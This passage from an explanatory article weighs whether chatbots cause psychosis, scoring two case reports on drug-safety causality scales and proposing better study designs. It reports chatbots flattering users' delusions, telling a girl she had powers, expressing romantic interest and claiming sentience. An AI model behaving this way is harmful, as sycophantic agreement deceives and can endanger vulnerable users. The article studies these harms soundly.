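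The negative tests therefore rule out some of the most worrying possible causes other than the chatbot, but several others remain. The girl had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and had not been sleeping. She had a history of anxiety, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and mood disorders ran in her family. About two months after the emergency visit she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

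That diagnosis makes Sarma's third possibility especially plausible. The woman may have been likely to develop bipolar disorder eventually, and months of late-night conversations may have brought on the first episode earlier. But an early manic phase could also explain why she stayed up so late. Aquilina reasonably concludes that chatbots may trigger or prolong serious mental illness together with other risk factors.

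### Scoring the two cases

The next table gives the Naranjo points that each case might receive. The strict columns follow LiverTox's instructions, which give no point for an ambiguous relapse or for improvement that treatment of the illness could explain. The lenient columns resolve most doubts in favor of the chatbot being the cause. The table omits questions that score 0 in every column.

| Question | Ms. A, strict | Ms. A, lenient | Girl, strict | Girl, lenient |
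|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Harm followed use | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Improved after stopping | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Returned on resuming | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other possible causes | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Varied with hours of use | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Objective evidence | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **7** | **2** | **4** |

The chatbot is a "possible" cause of the girl's illness on either reading. For Ms. A, the rating ranges from a weak "possible" to a strong "probable", depending mostly on how the rater interprets her relapse. The strict score is better because too many other things changed at the same time. Both cases also fit the WHO-UMC definition of "possible".

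When a patient has taken several drugs, assessors normally score each one and suspect the one with the highest total. Methylphenidate would score 3 on the strict reading of Ms. A's case, one more than the chatbot, because doctors already know that stimulants can cause psychosis. That extra point is a poor reason to blame the stimulant. Ms. A stopped and resumed both at roughly the same times, so the scale can hardly be used to tell them apart, and an old drug always gets a point for its known effects that a new product cannot get.

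The instructions also exclude risk factors from the alternative causes. This rule is easy to apply to the girl's family history, which made her vulnerable but could not produce mania on its own. Bipolar disorder itself is much harder to classify, because one rater might treat the diagnosis as a complete explanation and another might treat it as a vulnerability that the chatbot acted on.

### What a chat log can settle

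A complete log with times can settle some narrower questions, such as who first mentioned a belief, whether the chatbot added anything to it, and whether the user had already been awake all night before the first strange message. The girl seems to have chosen the subject of past lives, while the idea that she had powers came from the chatbot. In Ms. A's case, the central idea was her own. Adding a new false belief is stronger evidence against the chatbot than repeating one, although either could harm a vulnerable person.

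Influence is harder to measure across thousands of messages. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Those figures cover only what followed the user's message, so they don't show whether the chatbot had expressed romantic interest first.

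Mehta and colleagues, who modelled influence in both directions, used *Granger causality*. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if including it improves predictions made from the second's own past. For the 19 donors, the chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's later ones in this sense. On average, these chatbot messages raised the modelled odds of a delusional user message by a factor of about 1.5, roughly as much as the user's own earlier delusional messages did.

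Granger causality tests whether one thing helps predict another, which doesn't show that it caused it. If a man stops sleeping and becomes steadily more manic, a grandiose reply from the chatbot may come before his wildest message and help predict it, but he might have written the same message without that reply. Mehta and colleagues accept this limit and describe the correct time order as necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim.

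Whether the chatbot caused the harm also depends on what its replies are compared with. A lawyer may want to know whether a man would have fallen ill if the chatbot had disagreed with him, while a parent may wonder whether he would have been well if he had never used one. The answers could differ, since Mehta and colleagues point out that flatly contradicting a delusion often does not work. They did not model what happened after the chatbot refused or corrected a user. Researchers can replay an old conversation to a newer model and see a better reply, but they can't see how the person would have answered it.

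Computer simulations can at least show whether a proposed mechanism makes sense. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, talking to a chatbot that favours agreement. The simulated user could still spiral into a false belief, even when the chatbot could state only true facts, because it could choose the ones that supported the user's suspicion. So sycophancy can harm even a rational user, and stopping chatbots from making things up would not be enough to prevent it. But the "cause" in the title refers to simulated users, so the result makes it more plausible that a chatbot contributed to a case like Ms. A's without showing that it did.

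### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

Drug safety specialists usually want more than one case before they suspect a drug. To assess a series of reports, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses the Bradford Hill criteria, according to its page *Clinical assessment*. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill published these in 1965 as considerations for judging causation. They include how strong an association is, whether it appears consistently in different places, whether more exposure brings more harm, and whether the timing fits.

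Morrin and colleagues had a date of onset for 86 of the 185 Human Line reports, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. They note that in April, OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o and gave ChatGPT memory across separate chats. They add that the cluster may merely reflect growing use of chatbots.

The sycophantic update is a weak explanation for most of the cluster. OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days, so it is unlikely to have started an episode in August unless the person had already begun to spiral in April. The wider memory fits better because it stayed in use. The ordinary version of GPT-4o stayed in use too, and it was sycophantic enough to worry researchers, but it had been available since May 2024, so it doesn't explain why cases would begin to rise a year later.

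The way the reports arrived could by itself produce much of the pattern. The form's data begin on 7 August 2025, and the median length of symptoms was four months. A person who reported between August and October after four months of symptoms would have fallen ill between April and June. The apparent decline after September may also be misleading, because someone who became delusional in December, or a relative, had only until early February to realise it and send in a report.

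The press was covering such cases at the same time. Pierre and colleagues cite six stories published between 4 May and 8 August 2025, including one in the Wall Street Journal on the first day covered by the form's data and one in the New York Times the day after. Readers who recognised a recent episode in these stories would have been more likely to report it than readers whose relative had fallen ill in 2023. A wife who first connected her husband's behaviour with ChatGPT in June, after reading a story, might also date the harm from June.

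The King's researchers could check some of this with the data they have. If reports about Claude, Gemini and Character.AI cluster in the same months as those about ChatGPT, changes to GPT-4o can't be the main reason for the peak. About a third of the reports do not involve ChatGPT, which suggests that fewer than 30 of these have dates, so only a large difference would be visible. The researchers could also look separately at reports from the last three months of collection. If the peak moves later in those reports, its timing probably depends on when people reported. If it stays in the spring and summer of 2025, those months are worth a closer look.

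### Designs that would give better evidence

Researchers could compare each person's chatbot use shortly before the illness with their use some months earlier. Genes, childhood and personality are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain a difference. In an invented example, 40 patients provide their logs. Eighteen used a chatbot for more than four hours a day only in the two weeks before they fell ill, and four did so only in a two-week period some months earlier. The other 18 were heavy users in both periods or in neither, so they don't help the comparison. The ratio of 18 to 4 would suggest that heavy use multiplied the odds of falling ill by about 4.5.

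A weakness of this design is that people often talk more when they are becoming manic, so an increase in chatbot use could be an early symptom. Researchers could reduce this problem by using medical records and relatives' accounts to date the first symptoms, then excluding chatbot use after that date. They would also need to know about sleep, drug use and bereavement, which can change from one month to the next.

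The 19 donated logs lack a comparison group of similar users who came to no harm. What counts as similar depends on the question. A study of whether sycophantic replies are harmful should match users on hours of use, but a study of whether long hours are harmful should not, because matching would remove the difference being studied. Both studies should match users on age and earlier illness.

A prospective cohort study recruits people while they are well and records their sleep, symptoms and chatbot use before anyone knows who will fall ill. Morrin and colleagues recommend this approach, which avoids relying on a relative's memory. Such a study would have to be very large, because at the average incidence of psychotic disorders that Jongsma and colleagues found, 10,000 people would have fewer than three first episodes in a year. If heavy use doubled the risk, the number would rise to about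 five, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

A more practical cohort study would recruit patients from clinics for young people with early warning signs of psychosis. If 15% of them became psychotic within a year, 1,000 patients would provide about 150 cases. Such a study could test whether chatbots worsen or hasten psychosis in vulnerable people, but not whether they cause it in people with no warning signs.

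When a company replaces one model with another, the change can serve as a natural experiment because most users don't choose the date. If new cases fell among the company's users soon after a less sycophantic model arrived, but not among users of other chatbots, this would be fairly good evidence that the old model had done harm. Researchers would have to find the cases in hospital records, because the number of voluntary reports depends too much on news coverage, and clinicians would have to ask about chatbots in the same way throughout.

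Researchers would also have to measure how the chatbot behaved instead of relying on its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of GPT-5 run through the developer interface in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviours such as sycophancy outnumbered protective ones such as pushback by about ten to one. In October, protective behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar margin. Results for GPT-4o hardly changed between the two rounds, so a difference in testing is unlikely to explain the reversal. A study that treated GPT-5's release as the day ChatGPT became safer could have the wrong date. Even in October, GPT-5 in the ordinary chat window pushed back more than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply.

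**Randomised trials.** Mehta and colleagues are right that it would be unethical to give people a chatbot that might make them delusional. But a company could randomly give some users a new safeguard while the rest kept the existing product, as companies already do to test other features. Chat logs alone would not show who had fallen ill, so participants would have to agree to answer questionnaires or share their medical records with researchers.

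None of these designs appears to have produced published results on psychosis by early December 2026. The planned UCSF and Stanford study of patients' logs and treatment records may come closest.
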